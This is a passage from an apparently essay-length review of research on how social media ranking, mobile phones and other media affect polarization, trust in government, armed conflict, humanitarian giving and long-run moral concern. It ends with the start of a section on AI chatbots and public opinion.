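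In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts so far down the feed that people saw 91 percent fewer of them than a control group did. In the other, people saw about 11 extra flagged posts a day, which raised their exposure by 23 percent. After a week, compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Either effect could plausibly be as small as 0.2 degrees, but feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as they should if the posts were responsible. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't adjusting their answers to please the researchers.

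Piccardi and colleagues calculate that these effects are as large as about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show whether the effects last. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference was no longer detectable in the final survey.

The study, which *Science* published in November 2025, is the best evidence so far that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents. It also found no measurable drop in the time people spent on X or in how often they liked and shared posts. A platform might therefore be able to hide hostile posts without losing much of its users' attention. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss, which could still cost a company that sells advertising a lot of money.

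Piccardi and colleagues designed their own rankings, so their results don't show the effects of X's ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied those effects in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between the two.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their opinions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Affective polarization did not change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no clear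 effect on any of these opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues traced this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer by news organizations. Some people who switched to it began following conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing these activists' posts after going back to the chronological feed. Their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This may explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. The ranked feed may already have changed whom people followed, and turning it off would not have reversed that.

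One limitation is that people who used the chronological feed before the study had chosen it themselves. They were slightly older and better educated than the others and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who choose their own settings may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The opinion changes occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. X has surely changed how it ranks posts since 2023.

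Hiding hostile posts changed feelings about the other party, but X's own ranking did not. The ranked feed also contained more entertainment, which may have offset some of the hostility. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests another reason, that political identities may take longer than a few weeks to change. That can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings toward the other party in one week.

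### One user and a whole country

An experiment that compares people who leave Facebook with people who stay can miss effects that reach both groups. Suppose a party discovers that people share its posts more often when it insults its opponents, and its politicians start using the same insults on television. One woman leaves Facebook in September and her neighbor stays, but by November both have heard the insults many times and dislike the other party more than before. Comparing the two women would show no effect of Facebook, even though it made both of them more hostile. The law that protected a minority on both sides of the ridge created the same problem.

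Friends create a similar problem, because someone who leaves Facebook still spends time with people who use it. And if ten years of social media have made people dislike their political opponents, six weeks away may not undo that. Small effects in experiments are therefore compatible with either large effects on society or none, and deciding between the two requires other evidence.

Comparisons between countries provide the main evidence against a simple link between internet use and rising polarization. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, uses about forty years of surveys from 12 rich democracies. The United States had the largest increase: Americans rated their own party about 27 points above the other one in 1978 and about 56 points above it in 2020. Polarization rose more slowly in five countries, including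 France and Canada, and fell in six, including Germany, Sweden and Britain. People in all 12 countries started using the internet and social media during that time, so these media can't raise polarization everywhere by enough to outweigh other influences.

The American increase also began well before Facebook opened in 2004. In an earlier study, the same three economists found that polarization had risen most among older Americans, who were the least likely to use the internet or social media. Hostility that began online may have spread to older people through television or their children, but this possibility makes the theory harder to test.

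These comparisons don't rule out a substantial effect in some countries. Social media may add to hostility where two parties are already fighting over race and religion, as in the United States, but do little where several parties have to form coalitions. Something else may have reduced polarization in Germany by more than social media increased it. Twelve countries are too few to separate these explanations well. The 2-degree shift in the X experiment is small beside a 29-point increase in the American gap, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the experiment measured only feelings toward the other party.

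### Trust in government

The evidence that the internet has reduced trust in government covers many more countries. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), the economists Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. 3G networks were the first mobile networks fast enough for people to use social media comfortably on a phone. When a region got 3G, its residents' approval of their government tended to fall.

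This happened only where the government did not censor the internet, and the effect was stronger where it censored newspapers and television. People there seem to have learned from their phones what their newspapers had not reported. The Panama Papers, leaked in 2016, revealed the secret offshore companies of many politicians and their associates. After revelations like these, people came to see their governments as more corrupt, especially in regions with 3G.

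Trust can therefore fall because people have learned more. That fall can also help politicians who offer little except anger. As 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained none. If voters had only been learning about corruption, one might have expected all opposition parties to gain.

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and democracy in 2023. They found that digital media use was generally associated with more political participation and more exposure to news, most clearly in autocracies and new democracies. It was also associated with lower trust in institutions, more support for populists and more polarization, mainly in established democracies.

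This difference makes sense if the internet's effect depends on what media people already had. Someone whose president controls the only television channel can learn a lot online, while someone who already has a free press has less to gain and may get more rumors and insults. However, most of the studies reported only correlations, and people who distrust their government may go online because they also distrust the newspapers.

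## Have mobile phones and online networks fuelled or restrained armed conflict?

Even basic mobile phones might change how many people die in an armed rebellion, but the two best-known studies seem to disagree about whether they increase or reduce violence. *Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) found that organized violence was more common in parts of Africa with mobile coverage. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) found that new phone towers in Iraq reduced insurgent attacks.

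### Africa and Iraq

Pierskalla and Hollenbach divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometers across, and checked whether those with mobile coverage in 2007 were more likely to have deadly organized violence in 2008. Only 3.3 percent of squares had such violence. After adjusting for population, income, terrain, earlier conflict and distance from the capital, they estimated that coverage raised the risk in an otherwise average square from about 1 percent to 1.5 percent. In other versions of the analysis, the estimated increase was one to three percentage points. When they followed the same squares for three years, the risk of violence rose by about one percentage point in those that gained coverage.

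Fighting can also destroy towers, so the two researchers tried an instrumental variable, the quality of each country's business regulation, which affects how fast phone companies expand. The resulting estimate, that coverage raises the risk of violence by 18 to 29 percentage points, is much too large to believe. Well-regulated countries probably differ in other ways that affect violence.

Shapiro and Weidmann compared the locations and starting dates of more than 2,400 mobile phone towers in Iraq with about 169,000 attacks that American and allied forces recorded between 2004 and 2009. The timing of new towers depended a good deal on luck, such as how long a company took to settle who owned a site. When a district gained about two more towers than usual in a month, insurgents made about 10 percent fewer attacks there the next month. The effect faded after about two months, and it was only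 marginally statistically significant in the strictest version of the analysis.

Their second test is more convincing because it compares towers that brought a signal to places without one with towers that only added capacity where people could already make calls. Compared with the 120 days before a tower opened, attacks fell by about 40 percent around the first kind but not around the second. If companies had simply been good at guessing where violence was about to fall, attacks should have fallen around both.

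### Orders and tip-offs

Mobile phones help rebel commanders time ambushes and check that their men turned up, but they also let civilians report ambushes without being seen at a police station. Insurgents disagreed about which effect mattered more. Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that rebels in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that failed to maintain them.

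The Iraqi insurgents seem to have misjudged their interests. Attacks with homemade bombs fell most clearly after a new tower opened, even though a phone can set off a bomb. The Americans could also listen to insurgents' calls, but Shapiro and Weidmann think tip-offs explain more of the decline because attacks fell close to the new towers. A neighbor's tip is about a particular street, whereas eavesdropping helps soldiers catch leaders who move around a district.

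A tip is useful only if someone can act on it. The American army had helicopters, raiding parties and a well-advertised tip line, but many African governments had little of this, so phones in those countries may have helped rebels more than governments. Pierskalla and Hollenbach suggest much the same explanation. They also think the harm may be temporary, because phones help farmers and traders earn more, and people with better incomes have less reason to fight.

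### Violence that nobody reports

Part of the contradiction may come from how the researchers counted violence. The Iraqi figures come from soldiers, but the African ones come largely from news reports, and a journalist is more likely to hear about a killing if a witness has a phone.

Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested whether uneven news reporting could make phones appear to increase violence. He started with Afghanistan, where he had military records of nearly all insurgent attacks. Attacks in places with phone coverage were more likely to reach the international news. Phones appeared to increase violence in an analysis based on news reports, but the military records showed no effect. Weidmann then looked for signs of the same problem in Africa. He found that the apparent effect of phones shrank as the death toll rose, which is what we would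 expect if reporting is the problem, since a massacre of twenty people will probably make the news with or without a phone signal.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated this objection. They counted only fatal events, and found that coverage had a weaker effect far from capital cities, where one would expect phones to help reporters most. Hollenbach and Pierskalla (2017) returned to the question in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data*, with an appendix of further sensitivity tests and simulations. Shapiro and Weidmann calculated that reporting bias would have to be very large to explain the whole African result, but thought the true effect was probably much smaller than the estimate. That seems fair. The evidence that phones reduced attacks in Iraq is better than the evidence that they increased violence in Africa.

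### Radios and phones

Warren (2015), in *Explosive connections?*, used household surveys from 24 African countries to map radio and mobile phone ownership, and compared the maps with the locations of later violence. Places with more radios had less violence, while places with more phones had more. Warren argues that this contrast depends on which medium arrived first. The link between phones and violence was strongest where few people had radios, and almost disappeared where most did.

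In Warren's account, a broadcaster who can reach the whole country gains from messages that appeal to everyone in it, which helps governments build national loyalty. People mostly phone others like themselves, so phones favor messages that appeal to one group. Nearly everyone in Iraq already had access to mass media when mobile phones arrived, and Warren thinks this may be why phones did not have the same effect there.

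This theory is hard to reconcile with Iraq, where several of the television channels that opened after 2003 were openly sectarian. Warren acknowledges that hate radio in Rwanda also shows that a broadcaster can profit from dividing a country. He also relies on the same kind of violence data as Pierskalla and Hollenbach. He replies that biased reporting can't easily explain why places with more radios had less violence, which is a good point. But biased reporting might explain why phones mattered most where radios were scarce, if those places were also the hardest for reporters to reach.

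Phone calls can also weaken a government without turning groups against each other. *The political consequences of Africa's mobile revolution* finds that mobile coverage lets people in remote villages talk regularly with relatives in the city, and that the villagers trust their government less after hearing how hard city life is. If the relatives are right, the villagers lose trust because they are better informed.

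### Protest in bad years

The economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied protest across Africa from 1998 to 2012 in *Liberation Technology* (2020). Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in places with frequent storms, and they used lightning frequency as an instrumental variable for coverage. Phones led to more protest during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by missing work. People with phones responded more to bad economic news and to whether those around them were protesting. A phone lets someone ask a friend whether she is going, which provides some of the common knowledge that a crowd needs.

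People who march against food prices cooperate with each other but are in conflict with the government. The march may end with cheaper bread or with soldiers shooting into the crowd. Deciding whether it was a success or a failure for communication requires a view about whether the marchers were right, and we can't get that from counting protests.

### Myanmar

Until 2013, a SIM card in Myanmar usually cost well over $100. In 2014 new phone companies began selling SIM cards for about $1.50, and within four years roughly 20 million people were using Facebook. Many of them used no other part of the internet.

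In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began killing and expelling the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate, and said prosecutors should investigate the country's top generals for genocide. It called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hatred, and the company's response "slow and ineffective". The mission's chairman had earlier said that social media played a "determining role", but the mission's report said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to violence still needed to be examined.

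Facebook commissioned its own review from the consultancy BSR and, when it published the review in November 2018, agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence. In early 2015 the company had only two people reviewing posts in Burmese. A second group of UN investigators reported in 2024 that Myanmar's army had secretly run a network of 43 Facebook pages, some disguised as celebrity or entertainment pages, that spread hatred of the Rohingya.

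There is good evidence that Myanmar's army used Facebook for propaganda and that the company reacted too slowly. It is much harder to say whether fewer people would have died without Facebook. Soldiers carried out most of the killing, and they had commanders to give them orders. The army had also driven out more than 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before the country had public internet access. Facebook may have mattered more by persuading other citizens to approve of the killing or join in, but nobody has tested this with a comparison like the one between Rwandan villages with and without radio reception.

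In 2022, Amnesty International went further than the UN mission, arguing that Facebook's ranking software had actively promoted hateful posts and that the company had contributed substantially to the atrocities. Rohingya refugees had made similar claims in a lawsuit filed in California in December 2021, which asked for more than $150 billion. American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the refugees' lawyers asked the court to apply Myanmar's law instead. A federal court dismissed the case without a trial and did not decide whether Facebook had contributed to the atrocities. The Gambia has accused Myanmar of genocide in a separate case at the International Court of Justice, which concerns the responsibility of the state and not of Facebook.

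### Ethiopia

The war that began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 was far deadlier. *Silenced voices* (Ali, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of 311,000 to 808,000 deaths in two years. Based on interviews, focus groups and documents, it concludes that social media deepened ethnic hatred and led to violence. It also describes how women, who suffered widespread rape, were shut out of the peace negotiations. Interviews can show how people experienced the war, but not how much of the violence would have happened without social media.

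Phone and internet service was cut off in much of Tigray for most of the Tigray war, so many people there could not have read the online posts about them. The blackout hid some of the killing but did not stop it. Eritrean soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in the town of Axum in November 2020, and Amnesty could not publish a full account until February 2021.

In December 2021 the Oversight Board, which Facebook's owner Meta funds to review its decisions, recommended that the company commission an independent study of how its sites had spread hatred in Ethiopia. In October 2022 the UN's adviser on preventing genocide warned that people were using social media to compare ethnic groups to a virus or a cancer.

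The main court case concerns the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar. In the autumn of 2021, Facebook posts named him, showed his photograph and accused him of helping the rebels. In November gunmen followed him home and shot him. His son Abrham says he had asked Facebook to remove the posts, but it did not act until after his father's death. He and two other petitioners sued Meta in Kenya, where a contractor had moderated posts from the region. They want changes to Facebook's ranking software and a fund of roughly $2 billion for victims.

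In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled, over Meta's objection, that it could hear the case, but it did not decide whether Meta was to blame. Even if a court found that these posts led to this murder, that would not show how Facebook affected the course of the war.

### Ten dollars by text message

Phones also make it easier to help people in other countries. After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, Americans could give $10 to the Red Cross by texting "HAITI" to a short number. Within weeks, Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, announced that the campaign had raised more than $25 million (Ross 2020, *Mediated Humanitarian Affect*). Text donations to all charities for Haiti eventually reached about $43 million.

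A Pew survey of these donors found that half had given as soon as they heard about the campaign, and that most had heard about it on television. More than half later said they had not closely followed the rebuilding. Text messaging seems to have made it easier to act on sympathy that television had aroused, as Haskell's theory would predict. Text donations made up only about $32 million of the roughly $488 million that the American Red Cross raised for Haiti.

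Ross argues that online campaigns make people sensitive to particular events rather than to suffering in general. A 2012 video about Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, drew more than 100 million views in six days, but most rebel leaders have received far less attention.

The sums people give to different emergencies support Ross. Britain's Disasters Emergency Committee, a group of large charities that makes joint appeals, raised more than £400 million for Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022. Later that year it raised about £50 million after floods in Pakistan that affected 33 million people. It made no appeal for the war in Ethiopia. British donors had the same phones and could give to Pakistan as easily as to Ukraine, so the technology can't explain the difference. Ukraine was closer, its refugees were arriving in Britain, and it dominated the news for months.

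Some of the money for Ukraine also paid for fighting. The government's online fundraising site, UNITED24, raised more than $325 million in its first year and let donors choose among defense, medical aid and rebuilding. In June 2022 a Ukrainian charity collected about $20 million in three days to buy combat drones. The manufacturer donated the drones, so the charity bought the army access to a satellite instead.

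### Maps and warnings

Rescuers and civilians can also use phones to learn where the danger is. Kenyan bloggers and programmers created the website Ushahidi in 2008 to map reports of violence after a disputed election. In Haiti, after the 2010 earthquake, survivors texted requests for help to a free number, and volunteers abroad translated them from Creole and mapped them. Roberts and Marchais (2018) point out that digital data have revealed kinds of violence that traditional media had missed.

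These maps have the same weakness as the African conflict data. Shapiro and Weidmann note that Ushahidi works in cities with good phone coverage. An empty patch on the map may be peaceful or may have no signal. Statisticians at the nonprofit Benetech found a related problem in Haiti. Text messages seemed to show where buildings had collapsed, but they no longer helped to locate the damage once the statisticians accounted for where buildings had stood before the earthquake. The messages had mostly shown where people lived. Rescuers who relied on them could have passed over badly damaged areas where few people had working phones.

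The best evidence that phones save lives in war comes from Ukraine's air-raid alerts, which reach people through sirens and a phone app. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from millions of smartphones to see whether people moved after an alert. They estimated that the public's response may have prevented 35 to 45 percent of potential civilian casualties. They also found that people responded less as the war went on, and attributed 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in later months to this fatigue. These figures depend on assumptions about how many people would have died without taking shelter. The data also leave out people without smartphones, who probably include many of the elderly people who stayed near the front.

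## Has moral concern widened over the long run, and did communication cause it?

Europeans became much less likely to murder one another over the same centuries in which they acquired printing presses, telegraphs and radios. England had about 23 murders a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, about 7 in the sixteenth and about 1 in the twentieth. The criminologist Manuel Eisner compiled these estimates from studies of old court and coroners' records, and found large declines across western Europe. Medieval population figures are rough, and surgeons now save many people who would once have died of a stab wound, but neither problem is likely to explain a twentyfold fall. The trend can reverse for a while, as in the United States, where the murder rate doubled between 1960 and 1980 before falling again.

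Fewer murders need not mean a wider moral circle, since a man may stop stabbing his neighbors only because a judge would hang him.

The legal end of slavery is better evidence, since it protected people whom the law had treated as property. Britain freed the slaves in most of its colonies in the 1830s, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962, and Mauritania became the last country to do so in 1981. Practice has only partly followed the law. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people worldwide were in forced labor in 2021, or about one person in 290.

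Surveys show that what people say about minorities can change quickly. In 1958, 4 percent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, and in 2021, 94 percent did. Some of that change may come from people learning which answer to give, but Americans also became much more likely to marry someone of another race. Attitudes still differ widely between countries. In 2019, 44 percent of South Koreans told the Pew Research Center that society should accept homosexuality, up from 25 percent in 2002, but only 7 percent of Nigerians did.

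### Have wars become less deadly?

Whether war has declined depends partly on how one counts the dead. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker compared wars by the share of the world's population they killed. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, object that this makes old wars look worse. By their middle estimates, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people, about 5.4 percent of the world's population, while the Second World War killed 73 million, about 3.2 percent. Estimates for the rebellion run from 8 to 36 million, partly because a drop in the Chinese census may reflect a loss of tax collectors rather than deaths. At 8 million, the rebellion's share would almost equal the world war's.

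The share of people killed is useful for measuring individual risk, and the count for measuring total loss of life, but the choice between them can determine whether war appears to have become less deadly. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds that the risk of dying in battle fell between 1816 and 2007, but only after adjusting for the growth of the world's population.

Wars also vary so much in size that a few quiet decades are weak evidence of a trend. Cirillo and Taleb examined 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and found no trend over the past 500 years in how often large ones broke out. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Ten wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated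 histories in which wars started on their real dates but their sizes were drawn at random from the historical record. About 62 percent of these histories had five or fewer large wars in a period as long as the one after 1940. If large wars continued at the postwar rate, it would take roughly another hundred years to show that the recent peace was not due to chance.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in his book *Only the Dead*. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they are, apart from a drop in new conflicts at the end of the Cold War. He also estimated that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 percent chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle.

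In a review of the book, the economist Michael Spagat replies that Pinker never claimed a steady decline, only a jagged and reversible one that came mostly after 1945. He accepts that the rate at which wars start has not fallen since 1816, but thinks Braumoeller's evidence that their sizes have stayed the same is weak, and says that several papers have found a break around 1950. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports that Spagat and Pinker also object to concluding that nothing changed after the Second World War without directly comparing the periods just before and after it. Their objection is fair, because Clauset's test could easily miss a real but moderate improvement, and Clauset says that it rules out only a dramatic one.

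Recent violence does not support the optimistic view. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, and eight conflicts were between states, the most since the Uppsala program's records began in 1946, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports that about 76,500 of the dead were victims of what Uppsala calls one-sided violence, such as massacres of civilians. That was more than five times the figure for 2024. An Uppsala analyst told KETR (2026) that 2025 was the second deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide. Still, the 2025 death rate was about 3 per 100,000 people. On Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Second World War killed about 500 per 100,000 in an average year.

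### Chickens

For farmed animals, stated concern and practice have moved in opposite directions. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 49 percent of American adults supported a ban on factory farming and 75 percent said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. It estimates that about 99 percent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms, so most of these shoppers must be mistaken about what they buy or unwilling to admit it.

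People slaughtered about 7 billion chickens in 1961 and about 75 billion in 2022, while the human population grew to just over two and a half times its size. Concern for animals has had some effect on the law. The European Union, for example, banned bare wire cages for hens in 2012. But anyone who weighs a hen's pain as Singer does would have to set the suffering of these chickens against much of the progress among humans.

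### Splitting $1,000

The largest survey of moral universalism gives a snapshot of how people treat strangers. For *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked 63,788 people in 60 countries to divide an imaginary $1,000, for example between a friend and a random stranger from their own country, or between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. On average, people gave 37 percent to the more distant person. About a quarter always split the money evenly. Country averages ranged from around 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia.

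Women and younger people were more universalist almost everywhere, and religious people were somewhat less so. City dwellers and people with college degrees were more universalist in rich Western countries but less so in poorer ones. In countries where people give more to strangers, the gap between trust in people they know and trust in outsiders also tends to be smaller.

The answers are related to behavior, but not strongly. Within a country, people who split the money evenly were about 6 percentage points more likely to have recently helped a stranger than people who gave everything to the closer person. Boyer Kassem and Duchene, in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, also doubt that the standard instructions properly separate insiders from outsiders, because a person "from anywhere in the world" could be a compatriot. Ethiopia, the most universalist country in the survey, was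 entering one of the deadliest wars of the century when the interviews took place, between September 2020 and February 2021.

One survey can't show whether universalism has grown. Being 80 rather than 20 is associated with giving 4.7 percentage points less to the distant person. This means universalism is slowly rising if each generation keeps its values for life, but if people become less universalist as they age, it may not be changing at all.

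### A circle that moved

The essayist Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that histories of moral progress leave out the beings people have stopped caring about, and asks whether we should speak of "an expanding circle or a shifting circle". Ancient Greeks gave treasure to their gods and consulted oracles before making state decisions. In many societies the living fed their dead ancestors and kept land for them. In 1379 Bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, partly so that ten chaplains would pray for his soul. The college now says two prayers for him a year.

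Most people who ignore Apollo don't think he exists, so one could reply that they have changed their minds about a fact, not about who matters. Gwern anticipates this reply with C. S. Lewis's argument that nobody is humane for setting no mousetraps in a house he believes has no mice. By the same reasoning, Europeans did not become more humane when they stopped executing witches because they no longer believed in them, so the end of the witch trials would not count as a moral advance either.

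Singer could also answer that only beings who can feel pleasure or pain belong in the moral circle, which excludes gods and the dead. That standard is reasonable but modern, and a medieval bishop would not have accepted it as the measure of progress.

Prisoners are a harder case for Singer, since nobody doubts that they exist and can suffer. Gwern cites a Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were victims of sexual abuse in American detention in 2008. This shows how little many people care about prisoners, but not that people used to care more. Gwern also points out that some states abolished judicial torture and later restored it, and that China did so several times as dynasties rose and fell. Europe's abolition of torture in the eighteenth century could therefore be part of a cycle, even though it would look like a trend in a history that starts in 1700.

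### The good old days

Most people believe morality is getting worse. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected 177 survey questions about moral change that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, most respondents said morality had declined. Mastroianni and Gilbert found much the same in dozens of other countries.

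Yet when pollsters asked people about the present, such as whether they had been treated with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the present always looks worse than the past because people hear more about bad behavior than good, partly from the news, and because bad memories fade faster than good ones.

Complaints that a new medium has ruined people's morals are therefore poor evidence that it did, because people would probably have complained anyway. But answers that stay the same over time do not show improvement either. If people now expect more respect than their grandparents did, they could be treated better and still give the same answers.

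### Wealth and safety

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) attributes growing cooperation among humans to wealth, though the paper is mainly about why we see no alien civilizations. Well-being seems to rise with the logarithm of income, so each extra dollar matters less. If so, giving away $100 reduces well-being about a hundred times as much for someone who earns $1,000 a year as for someone who earns $100,000. Average income worldwide is now about fifteen times what it was at the start of the industrial revolution, so people on average lose much less well-being by helping others. Vallstrom adds that media that spread misinformation and division could counteract the growth in cooperation.

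The experiments that Vallstrom cites have mixed results. Rich people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, and young American adults have become more cooperative over 61 years. But when one person alone decides how to divide a sum with another, the share they give away shrinks as the sum grows.

People who can afford to be more generous also need not be generous to strangers, because a rich man can spend all his extra money on his children. Cappelen and colleagues found that people in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist. The correlation with income was only −0.24, and practically zero for choices between compatriots and foreigners. Their survey measures how people divide their generosity, not how much they have, so it doesn't refute Vallstrom. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth by itself widens moral concern.

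The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell put more weight on safety in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that humans evolved to respond to outsiders differently depending on conditions. People keep their concern within the group when disease, hunger and raids are common, but can extend it when life is secure and institutions let groups deal with each other peacefully. Their concern narrows again if the danger returns, or if they merely believe it has, so a propagandist can narrow it by inventing a threat. RTLM's broadcasts calling Tutsis cockroaches fit this account, as do the Ethiopian posts that compared ethnic groups to a virus.

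Some local evidence supports them. The economist Edward Miguel found that people in a rural district of Tanzania murdered about twice as many alleged witches, mostly elderly women, in years of drought or flood as in other years. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that nationalist parties in western Europe gained more votes in regions where Chinese imports had hurt local industry most. Trade can apparently narrow concern when it puts people out of work, even if it makes the country richer.

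### One world history

Stronger states, schools and political movements are also plausible causes. The state's role is clearest in the decline of murder, because courts gradually took over disputes that families had once settled violently. Printing explains that decline poorly. Venice was Europe's leading printing center around 1500, but by Eisner's figures Italy still had about 47 murders per 100,000 people in the sixteenth century and 32 in the seventeenth, several times the English rate.

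These causes and the media grew at the same time and affected one another. If printing made cities richer and wealth made their citizens kinder, a historian who adjusts for wealth will remove part of the effect of printing, while one who doesn't may credit printing with an effect that wealth would have had anyway.

A single event can have several of these causes at once. On March 7, 1965, state troopers in Selma, Alabama, beat people marching for the right to vote, and that night ABC interrupted a film to show the footage to tens of millions of viewers. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act five months later. Television spread the outrage, but there would have been nothing to film without the marchers, and the law would have meant little without a federal government strong enough to enforce it. We can't test whether the act would have passed without television.

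Comparing countries gives limited evidence about causes because countries influence each other. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850, after British warships had seized slave ships in its harbors, so Britain and Brazil do not provide independent evidence about what ends a slave trade.

Comparisons within countries are better evidence. Countries became democratic at different times, so in some of them the young have spent more of their lives under democracy than the old, and in others less. Cappelen and colleagues tested whether differences in universalism between age groups followed the same pattern. One standard deviation more experience of democracy was associated with 0.08 standard deviations more universalism. They found a similar pattern among migrants from different countries who now live in the same one. However, the 0.08 association is statistically significant only after the researchers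 corrected the answers of people who seemed to have confused the two recipients.

Changes in school-leaving ages provide another test. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall found that western Europeans who had to stay in school longer because of new laws were less hostile to immigration decades later. But the effect of schooling, like that of radio, depends on the content. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis remained more antisemitic around 2000 than Germans born earlier or later.

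No comparable study tracks a medium's effect on moral concern over a century. Print gave the campaign against slavery a much larger audience, and Indian villagers' attitudes toward women seem to have changed after cable television arrived. Communication has therefore probably helped widen concern in particular cases, but there is no evidence yet that it contributed more than wealth, schooling or stronger courts.

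### Explaining the twentieth century

Germany in 1933 had nearly universal literacy, thousands of newspapers, millions of radios and some of the world's best universities, yet it went on to murder six million Jews. This is hard to explain if communication or schooling widens moral concern by itself. It fits better with Harari's view that large networks will cooperate on whatever their leaders choose.

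Stronger states could explain the fall in murder, but states also did most of the killing in the twentieth century. In Germany in 1940, the risk of being murdered by a neighbor was low, but Jews were in grave danger from the police.

Wealth fits the history a little better. The Depression came just before Hitler took power, and Germans were much poorer then than they are now. But Europe went to war in 1914 after decades of growing prosperity. Vallstrom could say that Europe was not yet rich enough, but that would be more convincing if the income level had been specified in advance.

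Buchanan and Powell's account, that moral concern narrows when people feel threatened and widens when they feel safe, fits best. Germans had lived through defeat, hyperinflation and mass unemployment, and the Nazis told them that Jews were to blame. After 1945, western Europe became safer and richer, and its people became more tolerant. The account's weakness is that a historian can find frightened people before almost any massacre, and also in many places where no massacre followed.

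It is also possible that the world wars need no special explanation. In Clauset's simulations, where nothing about the world changed, a run of large wars as bad as that of 1914 to 1939 occurred about 11 percent of the time. But chance could explain only the number of large wars, not why the German government decided to kill every Jew it could reach.

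## Will AI chatbots pull public opinion together or apart?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are programs that answer questions in conversation. They run on large language models, software that learns to write from enormous amounts of text. Many people already ask chatbots about politics. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of Britain's 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32 percent had asked about political issues, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters.

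### Network news or the printing press?

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes diverging media, which make people's pictures of the world less alike, from converging media, which make them more alike. Printing was a diverging medium in the sixteenth century because it let readers compare texts that disagreed, as Eisenstein described. Matthews thinks social media have the same effect now because they give each user a different feed. Network television was a converging medium. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the American televisions in use at dinnertime were showing one of three network newscasts, which were much alike because the networks relied mostly on officials and established experts.

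Matthews is not nostalgic about this. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later, after the national mood changed, Smith could say the same things without trouble.

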